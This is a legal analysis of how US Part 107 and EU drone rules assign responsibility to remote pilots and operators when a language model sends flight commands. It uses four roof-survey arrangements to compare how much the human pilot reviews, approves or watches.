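# Who Answers for a Drone When a Language Model Sends the Commands: The Remote Pilot in US and European Law

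## The remote pilot's role and where a language model enters the chain of command

A remote pilot is the person in charge of a drone flight, whether they steer by hand or watch the drone follow a route by itself. Aviation law in the United States and Europe expects a human who can direct the aircraft and who answers for what it does. US law calls this person the remote pilot in command, while European and UK law uses the shorter term, remote pilot. The US rule, *Remote pilot in command* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires one for every small drone flight and makes that person directly responsible for it.

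Language models have recently begun to take over part of the pilot's work. A language model is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that takes in and produces text and can call software functions. If a programmer connects those functions to a drone, a user can type "fly to the far corner and take a picture", and the model will choose the flight commands and send them. The drone still has a pilot in the legal sense, but the pilot may not have chosen, or even seen, the command the drone is carrying out.

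### How a command normally reaches a drone

Even when a pilot flies a small drone with sticks, conventional onboard software called the autopilot keeps it stable and turns simple commands into motor speeds. The pilot often gives those commands from a ground station, a program on a laptop or tablet that shows the drone on a map. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms*, which collects definitions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, calls it indirect control when the pilot enters a waypoint and the onboard computer works out how to get there. A radio link carries commands to the drone and sends back its position and condition. If the link fails, the pilot can no longer manage the flight, and the drone must follow a procedure that somebody programmed beforehand, such as landing.

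Ground stations require a deliberate human action before the riskier commands. In QGroundControl, a widely used program, a person must click and hold a button until the program accepts a command to take off, land or return, according to the manual page *Fly Tools*. Stopping the drone is also simple, because QGroundControl has a pause command that *Fly View* says works during most operations and typically leaves a multicopter hovering where it is.

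A flight can therefore run automatically from takeoff to landing and still have a pilot. According to the National Academies, the FAA reasoned when drafting its small-drone rules that even a fully preprogrammed flight needs a command link, because the pilot must be able to take direct command to avoid a collision or give way to another aircraft.

The pilot must also be able to spot danger, and the basic rule for this is to keep the drone within visual line of sight. The FAA's *Summary of Small Unmanned Aircraft Rule (Part 107)* (2016) requires the drone to stay close enough for the pilot to be able to see it without binoculars or a camera, though a second person, the visual observer, may do the actual watching. By watching the drone, the pilot can tell where it is, which way it is heading, what other traffic is nearby and whether anyone below is in danger. Beyond visual line of sight, the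 pilot depends on instruments. This distinction matters more when a language model is involved, because what the pilot sees directly does not pass through the model or its software.

### What changes when a model sends the commands

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a system built at the University of California, Irvine, in which a language model sends commands to a drone. A program on the ground sends the person's request to the model, together with descriptions of 98 functions. The model replies with the name of a function and some values, for instance "take off" and a height. A server checks the function call against fixed limits and passes it to the autopilot in MAVLink, the message format that common open-source autopilots use. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model picks the next function until it signals that the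 job is finished.

Ramos Silva and Burke measured median times of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per round, depending on the model, with no upper bound on how long a round could take. A drone moving at 5 metres per second covers between 3 and about 16 metres during a median round. The model is therefore too slow to replace the autopilot, which stabilises the aircraft hundreds of times a second. It takes the place of the person at the ground station, who reads the situation and decides what the drone should do next.

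Hobbyists and developers can already connect a language model to a drone at home. The *Chat* page in the manual for ArduPilot, one of the main open-source autopilots, explains how to do this with ChatGPT. In its sample conversation, the user asks for a takeoff to 50 metres, and the assistant replies that the drone has already received the command. The sample does not show the user holding down a button in between. The page warns that the assistant sometimes picks the wrong flight mode or commands the drone to fly to positions many kilometres away. In *EchoPilot*, a hobby project for the rival autopilot PX4, a model turns the spoken request "Fly to bridge, orbit it, land there" into four function calls. The *MAVProxy MCP module*, an add-on, lets AI agents use a ground station's existing link to the drone, so a model's commands travel by the same route as the pilot's.

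### Four arrangements for photographing a roof

How much the pilot still does depends on who sends each command and who is watching. Suppose a contractor with a pilot's certificate has to photograph a warehouse roof. The contractor stands in the car park with a quadcopter and a laptop and types, "Photograph the whole roof from 20 metres up, then come back." The software can handle that request in four ways.

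In the draft arrangement, the model writes the mission and stops. A list of waypoints appears on the map after some seconds, while the drone is still on the ground. The contractor spends two minutes checking that the route stays clear of a mast next door, raises one waypoint and uploads the plan. Starting the mission takes another deliberate act. *Start Mission*, a page from a drone vendor's manual, tells the user to click a button and then confirm with a slider. The autopilot then flies the route without the model, and the contractor can watch and pause as on any automatic flight. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a research review, describes models that turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoint commands with no training for the task. It also describes TypeFly, a system that restricts the model to a small drone language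 so that it can produce a program in under half a second, fast enough to replan in mid-flight. Nobody has time to read a plan rewritten at that speed, so it no longer works as a draft.

Under the approval arrangement, the model proposes one command at a time, and the drone does nothing until the contractor approves it. Two seconds after the request, the screen shows "take off to 20 metres" and a button. The contractor presses it, and the drone climbs and hovers. The model then proposes flying to the north-west corner, and the contractor presses again. Sixteen photo positions require at least sixteen presses, and the contractor can't watch the sky while reading proposals. Each proposal may also look sensible on its own even when the route as a whole does not. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend such a button for dangerous commands, on a channel that the model can neither read nor write, but they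 have not built it.

The watched arrangement has no button. The motors start two seconds after the request, and the contractor learns of each command by seeing the drone carry it out. If the drone heads for the neighbour's yard, the contractor has to notice, decide that this is a mistake and act, all while it keeps moving. At 5 metres per second, it travels 15 metres during three seconds of doubt. The stop control must also bypass the model, because asking the model to stop takes at least one more round. When Ramos Silva and Burke flew real drones, in netted cages, a safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors directly. That is a reasonable last resort in a cage, but over a car park it would drop the drone on whatever is underneath, so the contractor would usually want a command to hover or land.

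In the unwatched arrangement, the model sends the same commands at the same moments, but the contractor is inside talking to the client. The drone takes off with nobody watching, and the contractor learns how the flight went from the model's closing message or from the drone itself. Such a flight can continue even if the connection breaks. In one simulation, started by a script with no language model involved, the server held the mission and completed a flight of nearly 38 minutes even though the script was disconnected for four minutes.

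A watched flight can become an unwatched one without any change to the software if the contractor looks down at a phone. An unwatched flight is not necessarily "autonomous" in the legal sense, since EU and UK law reserve that word for flights in which the remote pilot is not able to intervene. A contractor facing away from the drone with a working stop control in a pocket is able to intervene in the sense that the control would work, but not in the sense of being able to see when to use it.

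### Why one person is in command, and who else is involved

Aviation borrowed the idea of a single commander from ships. Writing in the aviation magazine AIN (2018), the pilot and consultant Stuart Lau traces the aircraft commander to the flying boats of around 1930, whose crews were large enough to need someone in charge. The US rule has changed little since. Lau explains that on the ground there is time to consult a dispatcher, but in the air somebody has to decide at once. The pilot in command therefore has unusual power, including the power to break any rule as far as an emergency requires, and has to answer for using it.

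Using a language model to send a drone's commands separates the power to direct the flight from the duty to answer for it. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM, Blanks, Cook and colleagues define authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility as the duty to carry a task through, and accountability as the obligation to answer for what happened. They argue that people can delegate authority and responsibility to automation, but that only a human or an organisation of humans can be accountable. They compare this to an airline that sends its aircraft to an outside repair shop and still answers for the maintenance. The comparison is limited, as they partly acknowledge, because whoever answers for automation needs some insight into how it decides and some means of configuring it. A contractor who uses a general-purpose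 chatbot has little of either.

The warehouse job involves at least four parties. The contractor in the car park is the pilot. The operator is the person or company that runs the operation, here the contractor's firm. In a one-person business, the pilot and the operator are the same person. The manufacturer built the drone and set its limits. The model's provider is a separate company. In the ArduPilot chat system, as a developer explains in *ArduPilot UAVs (aka drones) and ChatGPT-4 using MAVProxy's Chat module*, the model runs on OpenAI's servers while the user's ground station communicates with the drone. *EchoPilot* runs its model locally, so it doesn't need the provider's servers. Someone, possibly a volunteer, also wrote the software that connects the model to the drone.

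The Law Commission of England and Wales, in *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), wants a clear division between flights that a human can still control and those that no human can, so that duties fall on the right party. It expects responsibility to shift towards the operator once no pilot can intervene.

### Three ways of answering for a flight

If the drone comes down on a parked car, the contractor may face enforcement action by the regulator, criminal prosecution and a claim from the car's owner. These are separate proceedings with different tests, and paying for the damage does not protect the pilot's certificate.

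The regulator can impose a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction, or suspend or revoke the certificate. Speciale and Venhuizen (2007), in *The Pilot in Command and the FARS*, reviewed how this works for crewed aircraft in the United States and concluded that the pilot in command is "almost always" responsible. A pilot can avoid a violation by showing reasonable reliance on someone else. Since a 1992 decision of the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, that defence has required three things: the task was another person's responsibility, the pilot had no independent duty or ability to check, and the pilot had no reason to doubt the other's work. No case in their review involves a language model, but the test looks hard to meet for someone who relied on one. The contractor could have checked the route on the map or watched the drone, and ArduPilot's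 own manual gives reason for doubt. Other people can also be at fault, and in one case the Board upheld a fifteen-day suspension for a second pilot's own conduct without treating him as the pilot in command.

*The impact of the domestic legal framework*, a Leiden University study of pilots' criminal liability, found few cases. The courts in those cases considered technical defects and the weather as well as what the pilot did or failed to do. A criminal court could presumably weigh a model's unexpected command in the same way.

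Compensation for the car's owner may not depend on blame. In the UK, the Law Commission explains, aviation law already makes aircraft operators strictly liable for damage to third parties, which means they pay even when they were not at fault. The owner would have a claim against the contractor's firm without proving that anybody made a mistake. It is less settled whether the firm could recover the money from the drone's manufacturer or the model's provider, and the Commission thinks product liability for aircraft that rely on AI may need more work.

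The contractor's case raises two questions. When a model has chosen the commands, is a human still legally responsible for the flight? And can that human, with the view and time available, still do the job that the law assumes? If a human is responsible but can't do that job, they will be held accountable for a flight they had no real chance to correct.

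## United States: Part 107 and commands sent by a language model

Part 107 is the set of federal rules for civil drones that weigh less than 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms) at takeoff. It covers the contractor's paid job at the warehouse, while recreational flights fall under a separate statute. The FAA issued the rules in 2016, years before a pilot could direct a drone by typing to a chatbot. In June 2026, eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* had no clause on language models, so the contractor has to apply clauses written for people and autopilots.

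### The duties that come with command

Under section 107.19(a), every flight needs a designated remote pilot in command. A model can't fill this role because section 107.12(b) reserves it for people with a remote pilot certificate. Applicants must be at least 16, understand English and pass a knowledge test, though people who already fly crewed aircraft can take a training course instead of the test. Pilots may transfer command to one another during a flight, but the FAA's advisory circular on Part 107, *AC 107-2A* (2021), limits this to certificated pilots who can both keep the drone in sight. A contractor who tells a chatbot to take control therefore remains in command.

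Section 107.19(b) makes the pilot directly responsible for the drone system and gives them final authority over its operation, regardless of who or what chose a particular command. Section 107.19(d) also requires the pilot to ensure that the operation complies with every applicable rule. If the contractor asks for 20 metres and the model takes the drone to 500 feet over open ground, where the limit is 400 feet, the contractor has still broken the rule. If the drone then does more than $500 of damage to a parked car, the pilot must report the accident to the FAA within ten days.

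The contractor must also plan for losing control of the drone. Section 107.19(c) requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property after a loss of control "for any reason". During the rulemaking, an air transportation programme at NC State University called this unrealistic. The FAA replied in the Federal Register (2016) that nobody can prevent every hazard, but that pilots must do "everything possible to minimize risk and harm". Pilots may choose how to do this. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.19 Remote pilot in command*, an aviation lawyer's compilation of FAA texts, includes the agency's examples of using trees or netting as barriers and having staff keep bystanders out.

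It is less clear when a model's mistake amounts to a loss of control. The FAA mostly discussed broken radio links and mechanical failures. A drone that flies smoothly into the wrong yard is still under control if the contractor can stop it at once, but arguably not if the stop command has no effect. Because the clause covers loss of control for any reason, a careful pilot would prepare for both cases, for instance by setting a boundary in the autopilot that the model can't change and by keeping people out of the car park.

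Section 107.23(a) prohibits careless or reckless operation that endangers someone else's life or property. The test is human conduct, so a bad command from the model doesn't prove a violation by itself. A person might violate the rule by launching a drone over a busy car park with an untested chat assistant in control, or by leaving the assistant in control after it has already sent the drone the wrong way. Section 107.15(b) covers the second case more directly, because it prohibits anyone from continuing a flight once they have reason to know that the system is no longer safe.

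Section 107.15 also requires the pilot to check the system before each flight. The system is defined to include the components that control the aircraft, if they are required for safe and efficient operation. Chat software that sends commands from the laptop probably counts. A model on a distant server is harder to classify, since the drone can fly without it and the contractor cannot inspect it. The pilot can do little more than send the model a test request before takeoff. A successful test is weak evidence, because the model may answer the same request differently the next time.

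### What the FAA wrote about automated flight

The most important clause for a drone commanded by a model is 107.19(e), which requires the pilot to have the ability to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules. The FAA explained what this means in the preamble, the commentary it published with the 2016 rule. Among the commenters, ALPA, the airline pilots' union, generally opposed automated flight, while the Property Drone Consortium wanted the FAA to permit automated flights in which the pilot need not intervene but always could.

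The FAA allowed automated flight on the condition that the pilot can change the drone's route or altitude or order it to land immediately. Pilots may do this by hand or "through commands using automation", and the preamble lists some commands that would be enough: climb, descend, land now, go to a new waypoint, orbit, return home.

The FAA imposed the condition because it had too little evidence that equipment on a drone could detect other aircraft well enough to replace a pilot's eyes. Without human input, a drone might break section 107.37 by failing to give way to a helicopter. The FAA also stressed section 107.39, which generally prohibits flight over people who are not taking part in the operation. The power to redirect the drone exists so that a human who notices a hazard can act on it.

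The FAA repeated these passages almost word for word in the 2021 circular, which it lists as active, but changed the 2016 version's heading, "Autonomous Operations", to "Automated Operations". The preamble and both versions of the circular describe a flight in which the pilot enters a plan at the control station, the station sends it to the autopilot, and equipment on the drone flies it. A language model that chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one doesn't fit this description, because the pilot has no complete plan to read before takeoff. But the FAA wrote only that automated operations are "generally" of the planned kind, so the description doesn't exclude such a model. Since the pilot needs the power to intervene even when the route is known, the pilot presumably needs at least as much when it is unknown.

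If the contractor types "land now" to the model, the message is arguably a command using automation, but relying on it is hard to reconcile with an ability to make the drone land immediately. The message takes at least one more round through the model, with no guaranteed time limit, and the model can misread it. A pause or land control on the ground station avoids the delay, provided that the software then blocks further commands from the model. Otherwise the model may respond to the drone hovering short of its target by sending it onward again.

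### Line of sight, preparation and one drone at a time

Section 107.31, the line-of-sight rule, requires the pilot, the person manipulating the controls and any visual observer to be able to see the drone throughout the flight, even if the observer does the watching. The contractor can therefore bring an observer and spend more time reading the laptop, but may not go indoors and leave the observer outside, because the pilot must still be able to see the drone.

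A pilot may lawfully look away from the drone for a moment. In the circular, the FAA accepts that a pilot may glance down at the controller to check the battery, or briefly lose sight of the drone, as long as the pilot regains sight of it as soon as practicable. The FAA deliberately set no time limit, because a fixed allowance could permit a dangerous interruption. Reading one short message from a model seems similar to checking a display, but reading a paragraph of the model's reasoning every few seconds seems more like a separate task.

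Before takeoff, section 107.49 requires the pilot to assess the weather, the airspace, the people and property nearby and any other hazards on the ground. The pilot must also ensure that the links between the ground station and the drone work and that the battery will last for the intended flight. These duties are easier to meet when somebody knows the route. If the model will choose the route during the flight, the contractor has to assess everywhere the drone could go and set a time limit, because otherwise there is no intended flight time to compare with the battery life. The duty to check links doesn't mention the internet connection to the model's provider, although flight planning may depend on it.

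Section 107.35 limits each person to one drone at a time. In comments on the proposed rule, companies told the FAA that software already allowed one pilot to control several drones safely. The FAA answered in the 2016 preamble that several drones would split the pilot's attention, and that if they worked as one system, a single lost link might bring down the whole group. It added that pilots may not use automation to get around the limit. A model can send commands to two drones at once, but it can't count as the second pilot. Two contractors could presumably use the same model, each commanding one drone and able to override the model.

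### Who is manipulating the controls?

If the contractor's office assistant, who has no certificate, types the request, whether this is lawful depends on who is "manipulating the flight controls". Part 107 uses this phrase repeatedly without defining it, and no definition was needed when people flew drones with a pair of sticks. The FAA had proposed to call the person at the controls the "operator", but it dropped the term and created the remote pilot in command instead, according to the preamble passages in Rupprecht Law's *Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating*. The model cannot be the one manipulating the controls, because 14 CFR 1.1, also in the eCFR, defines a "person" as an individual, a company or other association, a government body or a representative of one of these.

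The remote pilot could be the person who manipulates the flight controls. Part 107 defines a control station as an interface that the remote pilot uses to control the flight path, and a laptop with a chat window fits that definition. On this reading, the model is a control that the contractor manipulates by setting it up, supervising it and overriding it. The assistant has only made a request, like a client who asks for another picture of the chimney, and needs no certificate. This reading is convenient for a business, but it is strained when the assistant's sentence starts the motors and the contractor has done nothing.

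If the assistant is at the controls, section 107.12(a)(2) applies. The assistant may type only under the direct supervision of a remote pilot in command who can immediately take direct control. The circular gives examples of how to do this: a second control station that overrides the first, standing close enough to take over the controls, or an automated safe mode, such as a hover, that the pilot can trigger at once. The flight can comply if the contractor is beside the assistant and has a reliable pause button within reach.

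Who counts as the person at the controls also matters under 107.31, which requires that person to be able to see the drone. If it is the assistant, typing from an office across town would break the line-of-sight rule even if the contractor stood in the car park and watched the whole flight. The same flight is lawful if the contractor counts as the person at the controls.

Or perhaps nobody is manipulating the controls. The FAA's account of automated flight gives this reading some support, because it distinguishes manual manipulation from commands sent through automation and attributes the control inputs to equipment on the drone. Section 107.12(a) restricts what a person may do with the controls, so it would not apply, and the assistant would not need supervision under it even though the assistant's words set the drone moving. The flight would still need a certificated pilot in command, with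 all the duties in 107.19.

The FAA's 2016 reasoning supports treating the person who types as the person at the controls, at least when the request leads straight to flight. The agency let uncertificated people fly under supervision because the supervising pilot exercises the judgement and could fly the drone alone. It required that the pilot be able to take over immediately, to correct a beginner's mistake before it became dangerous, and a badly worded request is that kind of mistake. The argument is stronger for "climb to 20 metres", where the person typing has chosen the manoeuvre, than for "photograph the roof", where the model chooses all of them. The safer assumption for a firm is that anyone whose typing can move the drone needs either a certificate or a certificated pilot close by.

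The assistant may not fly alone under any of these interpretations. A federal statute requires anyone who navigates an aircraft under way as its commander, pilot or crew member to hold an airman certificate, and the FAA's exception for beginners applies only when a certificated pilot closely supervises them. Without such a pilot, either an unsupervised person is at the controls or the flight has no qualified commander.

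It is not useful to treat the company that provides the model as the one flying the drone, even though a company is a "person" and its servers produce the commands. Only an individual can qualify for a remote pilot certificate, so any flight that used the company's model would be unlawful unless the company somehow flew under the contractor's direct supervision.

### When the company is answerable too

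Under 14 CFR 1.1, to "operate" an aircraft means to use it, cause its use or authorise its use, with or without a legal right to control it. A firm that sends an employee to photograph a roof with a chat-controlled drone has authorised the use, so both the firm and the pilot are operating the drone.

The firm is therefore bound by the clauses that begin "no person may operate", which include the rules against careless or reckless operation, flying a system in an unsafe condition and flying over people. Suppose a firm gave its pilots a chat assistant that had already sent drones off course on earlier jobs. The FAA could pursue the firm under 107.23 for that decision if the resulting flight put somebody in danger, and could separately pursue the pilot for going ahead.

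The duties in 107.19(b) to (e) and 107.49 fall only on the remote pilot in command, even if a manager chose the software and the pilot had no say in the choice. One could argue that the model provider's software "causes" the drone's use, but the argument looks weak because the provider sells a general service and doesn't decide that any particular aircraft should fly.

### What the FAA has said about AI

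As of December 2026, there is no known FAA legal interpretation on commands issued by an AI system. These interpretations are letters in which the agency's lawyers answer a question about the rules. Rupprecht Law's *FAA drone legal opinions database*, an incomplete list covering 2014 to 2018, includes letters on takeoff weight and where to keep a drone's manuals, but none on automation. A letter on AI commands would not settle the matter, since a judge could disagree with it.

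The FAA comes closest to addressing this question in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a policy document about aircraft systems in general. The roadmap says that AI may have some control over a flight but "is not accountable for anything", and that the people who design and maintain the AI are accountable unless the law allocates that responsibility elsewhere. The FAA also expects responsibility to move from the human operator to the system's designer as automation takes over human tasks.

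This offers the contractor little help under Part 107, because section 107.19 assigns responsibility to the pilot. The roadmap also assumes a designer who has to satisfy the FAA that a system is safe. Most Part 107 flights have no such designer, because section 107.2 exempts the drones from the agency's usual certification procedures. The contractor therefore answers for the behaviour of software that the FAA has never examined. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) predicts that automation will reduce reliance on individual decisions, but it doesn't discuss who answers for a decision that an AI system makes.

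### The four arrangements under Part 107

**The draft arrangement complies.** The contractor reads the model's waypoints on the map, corrects them and uploads the plan. The FAA described this kind of automated flight in 2016, and the rules don't restrict who or what may write a plan. The contractor is clearly the person at the controls and knows the route in time for the preflight assessment. An uncertificated assistant could prepare the draft, as long as the contractor checks and uploads it. A contractor who uploads a plan unread is just as responsible for it, and would have trouble denying carelessness if the drone hit the neighboring mast.

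Having the contractor approve each command probably complies with Part 107. The contractor authorises every command, so there is little dispute about who is manipulating the controls. If the assistant presses the approval button instead, the supervision rule applies. There is some doubt about the line-of-sight requirement, because reading the proposed commands takes attention away from watching the drone, but adding an observer largely solves this. The contractor also needs a way to halt a command after approving it, since somebody may walk under the drone before the next approval.

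No clause prohibits the arrangement when the contractor watches the drone, but whether it complies with Part 107 is doubtful. The contractor has a good case under 107.19(e) over an empty, fenced site if they have a stop control that bypasses the model and have set firm limits on height and distance. The case is much weaker over the warehouse car park. The pilot must keep the drone from flying over bystanders, and the FAA expects pilots to consider its course and speed and the chance of a sudden failure. Here the contractor learns the course only when the drone turns. The FAA could argue that a pilot who accepts that delay near people has broken 107.19 before anything goes wrong.

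Section 107.21 lets a remote pilot break the rules in an emergency. The contractor could, for example, fly the drone over a bystander to avoid a helicopter. But the section does not excuse the earlier decision to fly without an adequate stop control.

The unwatched flight does not comply with Part 107. The contractor is indoors with the client and can't see the drone, which breaks the line-of-sight rule in 107.31 even if the flight is short and uneventful. Nobody is looking for other aircraft or for people below. Even with a working stop control, the contractor can't tell when to use it, so the flight meets 107.19(e) in name only, at best.

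### Which rules the FAA can waive

A company can apply for a waiver of a Part 107 rule only if section 107.205 lists that rule, and it does not list section 107.19.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Can the FAA waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| 107.12, certificate and supervision | The pilot and the person at the controls | No |
| 107.15, safe condition of the system | Anyone who operates the drone; the pilot does the preflight check | No |
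| 107.19, responsibility and ability to direct | The pilot | No |
| 107.23, careless or reckless operation | Anyone who operates the drone, including a firm | No |
| 107.31, line of sight | The pilot, the person at the controls and any observer | Yes, except to carry other people's goods for payment |
| 107.35, one drone at a time | The pilot, the person at the controls and any observer | Yes |
| 107.39, flight over people | Anyone who operates the drone, including a firm | Yes |
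| 107.49, preflight duties | The pilot | No |

So the FAA can allow a pilot to fly without seeing the drone, or to fly many drones at once, but it can't waive the pilot's responsibility or the requirement that the pilot be able to direct the aircraft. The pilot of a drone light show can still be penalised, and in 2025 the FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at a show in Orlando.

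With a line-of-sight waiver, the contractor could lawfully sit indoors and follow the roof survey on a screen while the model sent the commands. The contractor would still need enough information to notice a problem and a control that worked in time. If the contractor left the screen on and went to a meeting, the waiver would resolve the breach of 107.31 but not the problem under 107.19(e).

An applicant must describe the proposed operation completely and show that it can be safe, which is difficult when nobody can predict the model's next command. The applicant could instead describe the limits on the model, including how far and how high the drone can go and what happens when the pilot presses stop. The FAA may attach conditions, such as requiring an approval button or a stop control that the model can't reach. An ordinary flight within line of sight involves no such review, so the contractor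 can connect a chatbot to the drone and fly the job the same day.

Besides waivers, some operators hold individual exemptions under federal statute, and flights under an exemption generally follow its terms instead of Part 107. The FAA has also proposed a new Part 108 for longer-range flights, which would shift much of the burden from the pilot to the operating company, according to Autonomy Global's *U.S. Drone Rules Go Hardline*.

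## European Union: the open and specific categories

US law puts most of the duties of a drone flight on the remote pilot in command, while EU law divides them between the remote pilot and the operator according to the flight's risk. The main EU text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), creates three categories. Flights in the open category need no permission beforehand. Flights in the specific category normally need an authorisation from a national authority, which first reviews the operator's risk assessment. The certified category covers flights such as those carrying passengers and does not apply to the warehouse job.

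The EU's general law on aviation, Regulation 2018/1139, defines the remote pilot as a natural person who operates the flight controls or, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change it. A language model is not a natural person, so it can't be the remote pilot in Europe either. But a contractor who watches the drone and can step in is doing the pilot's job even if the model sends every command, so EU law mostly avoids the American difficulty over who is "manipulating the flight controls".

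### Duties in the open category

An open-category drone must weigh less than 25 kg at takeoff, stay within 120 metres of the ground, keep a safe distance from people and, with narrow exceptions, remain in the pilot's sight. It must also carry a class label from C0 to C4, unless somebody built it for their own use or a transitional rule for older drones covers it.

*UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions*, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes with its own explanations, limits home-built drones of 250 grams or more to subcategory A3, at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas. Because of the warehouse's location, a hobbyist who has connected ChatGPT to a home-built one-kilogram ArduPilot drone can't photograph the warehouse in the open category under any of the four arrangements. The contractor needs a C0 or C1 drone, which may fly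 in subcategory A1, or a C2 drone, which may fly in A2 and normally has to stay 30 metres from uninvolved people.

Point UAS.OPEN.050 requires the contractor's firm, as the operator, to designate a remote pilot for each flight, develop procedures suited to the risk, and train anyone else who supports the flight. An office assistant who types requests to the model would presumably count as support staff, and would need to complete an on-the-job course developed by the firm and be familiar with the manufacturer's instructions. Part 107 has no equivalent training rule for such a person.

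UAS.OPEN.060 sets out the pilot's duties. During the flight, the pilot must keep the drone in sight, scan the surrounding airspace thoroughly and discontinue the flight if it puts other aircraft, people, animals, property or the environment at risk. The pilot must also have "the ability to maintain control" of the drone, except when the link is lost or the drone is a free-flight model, which has no external control.

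EASA explains that this ability means the pilot should concentrate on the flight and operate only one drone at a time. Autonomous operations are not permitted in the open category, and the pilot must be able to take control at any moment. EASA also says that handing the drone over to another command unit in flight is forbidden, although neither UAS.OPEN.050 nor UAS.OPEN.060 explicitly states that ban.

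"Take control" may mean more than pressing a button that makes the drone land. EASA recommends that A2 pilots practise resuming manual control when an automatic system has made the situation dangerous, and pilots should show that they can handle each automated feature of their drone. A contractor with only a laptop and a chat window would struggle to do either, but would be in a much better position if they also held the drone's ordinary hand controller and had practised interrupting the model with it.

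### What counts as an autonomous flight

The open category excludes autonomous operations, so the contractor needs to know whether a flight directed by a language model counts as autonomous. Article 2(17) of the regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The definition does not mention artificial intelligence or how the drone chooses its route.

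EASA has given the public a rather different description. In an FAQ entry, *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), EASA describes an autonomous drone as one that flies safely without a pilot's intervention because AI enables it to cope with unforeseen events. An automatic drone flies a route that the operator set before takeoff, and the pilot takes over if something happens that the drone was not programmed to handle. In another answer, EASA (2020) describes fully autonomous drones as flying without the need for a pilot to intervene. A pilot may well still be able to stop a drone that does not need one to intervene.

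Suppose the drone's camera shows scaffolding on the north side of the warehouse that is not on the map. The model drops two photo positions, adds a third and carries on while the contractor watches, ready to pause the flight. This flight is not autonomous under Article 2(17), because the pilot can intervene, but it looks autonomous under the FAQ, because AI has dealt with an unforeseen event and nobody fixed the new route in advance.

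Article 2(17) is binding because it is part of a Commission regulation, and EU regulations apply directly in every member state, whereas an FAQ answer is only an explanation. EASA has acknowledged the same limit in its *Guidelines for UAS operations in the open and specific category* (2025), which carry a notice that they are not legally binding and can't modify the regulation. Even EASA's compilation of the rules, *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), is not an official publication.

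The regulation also contains evidence against the FAQ's account of automatic flight. In subcategory A1, it permits "follow-me" mode, in which the drone follows the pilot at a set distance. Nobody fixes that route before takeoff, yet the Commission exempted the mode only from the line-of-sight rule. This shows that an unplanned route alone does not make a flight autonomous, though the comparison is imperfect because the drone's path still depends on where the pilot walks.

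The FAQ still matters to the contractor because an inspector may have read it and because EASA's reasoning also applies to a language model. EASA keeps autonomous drones out of the open category because they need more technical verification than the category provides for, and nobody has verified a general-purpose chatbot as a flight controller. The contractor would have the better legal argument, but the authority might disagree.

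It is less clear how much ability to intervene the pilot needs. In its *Draft acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance material (GM)*, EASA excluded from autonomous operation any flight phase in which the pilot loses that ability because of a broken link or an emergency procedure. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority takes a similar view in *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, where an automatic return home after a lost link is not autonomous. A brief, unplanned loss of control therefore probably doesn't make a flight legally autonomous. Neither text covers a pilot who has a working stop control but too little time to use it.

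In the open category, a C2 drone with its low-speed mode set to 3 metres per second may fly as close as 5 metres to an uninvolved person if the pilot has assessed the conditions. It covers that distance in about 1.7 seconds. For A3 flights, EASA suggests a distance based on a human reaction time of two seconds. A slow language model takes more than two seconds per round, so a typed request to stop could arrive after the drone had reached the person. A pilot who relies on such a request can nominally intervene but would have trouble showing an ability to maintain control.

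### Manufacturer's instructions, command units and class labels

UAS.OPEN.060 also requires the pilot to fly in accordance with the manufacturer's instructions. EASA's *What are my responsibilities as a remote pilot in the 'open' category?* (2020) describes this as following the user manual. If the manual permits outside software to send commands, for example through an interface that the manufacturer provides, the contractor only has to respect the stated limits. If it prohibits outside control software, connecting a chatbot breaks the rule even if the flight goes perfectly. Many manuals presumably don't mention language models. The pilot only has to follow the instructions that exist, so such a manual doesn't prohibit their use, but a cautious firm would ask the manufacturer and keep the reply.

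Whether the model is the "other command unit" to which the pilot may not hand over in flight depends on the equipment that carries its commands. The glossary to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) defines a control and monitoring unit as the equipment that controls and monitors the drone remotely. If the model's commands travel through the laptop and radio link that the contractor is already using, the equipment stays the same and there has been no handover. The case is harder if the contractor takes off with a hand controller and then lets a separate computer, with its own link, fly the survey, because that looks like a second unit.

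It is more sensible to treat the hand controller and the laptop as one set of control equipment when the same pilot has both within reach. A literal reading of the ban would also prohibit the contractor from grabbing the hand controller to stop a model that is flying the drone from the laptop, which would conflict with EASA's requirement that the pilot be able to take control at any time. The contractor can avoid the question by using software that shares the existing link.

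An operator should not modify a drone that has a class label in a way that breaches the product requirements for its class, unless the manufacturer foresaw the change and documented it. According to EASA, the changes that breach those requirements are those that take the drone's weight or performance outside the manufacturer's specifications or instructions. Chat software on the laptop does not change either if it sends only commands that the drone already accepts. Software that switches off the drone's geo-awareness function, which warns the pilot about restricted airspace, would be a problem because C1 and C2 drones must have that function active.

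Running the model on a small computer attached to the drone puts the drone's class label at greater risk. Operators may add a payload that the manufacturer allows, but the European Commission's definition of payload excludes equipment used to control the aircraft. The payload rule therefore doesn't cover the added computer, which may well count as a modification unless the manufacturer has provided for it. If the modification breaches the class requirements, a C1 or C2 drone loses its label and may fly only in the specific category.

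### Who does the pilot's job when there is no pilot

A flight that fails any open-category condition moves to the specific category. The contractor's firm must then assess the risks and apply for an authorisation, unless the flight fits an EU standard scenario, which requires only a declaration, or the firm holds a certificate that lets it approve its own operations.

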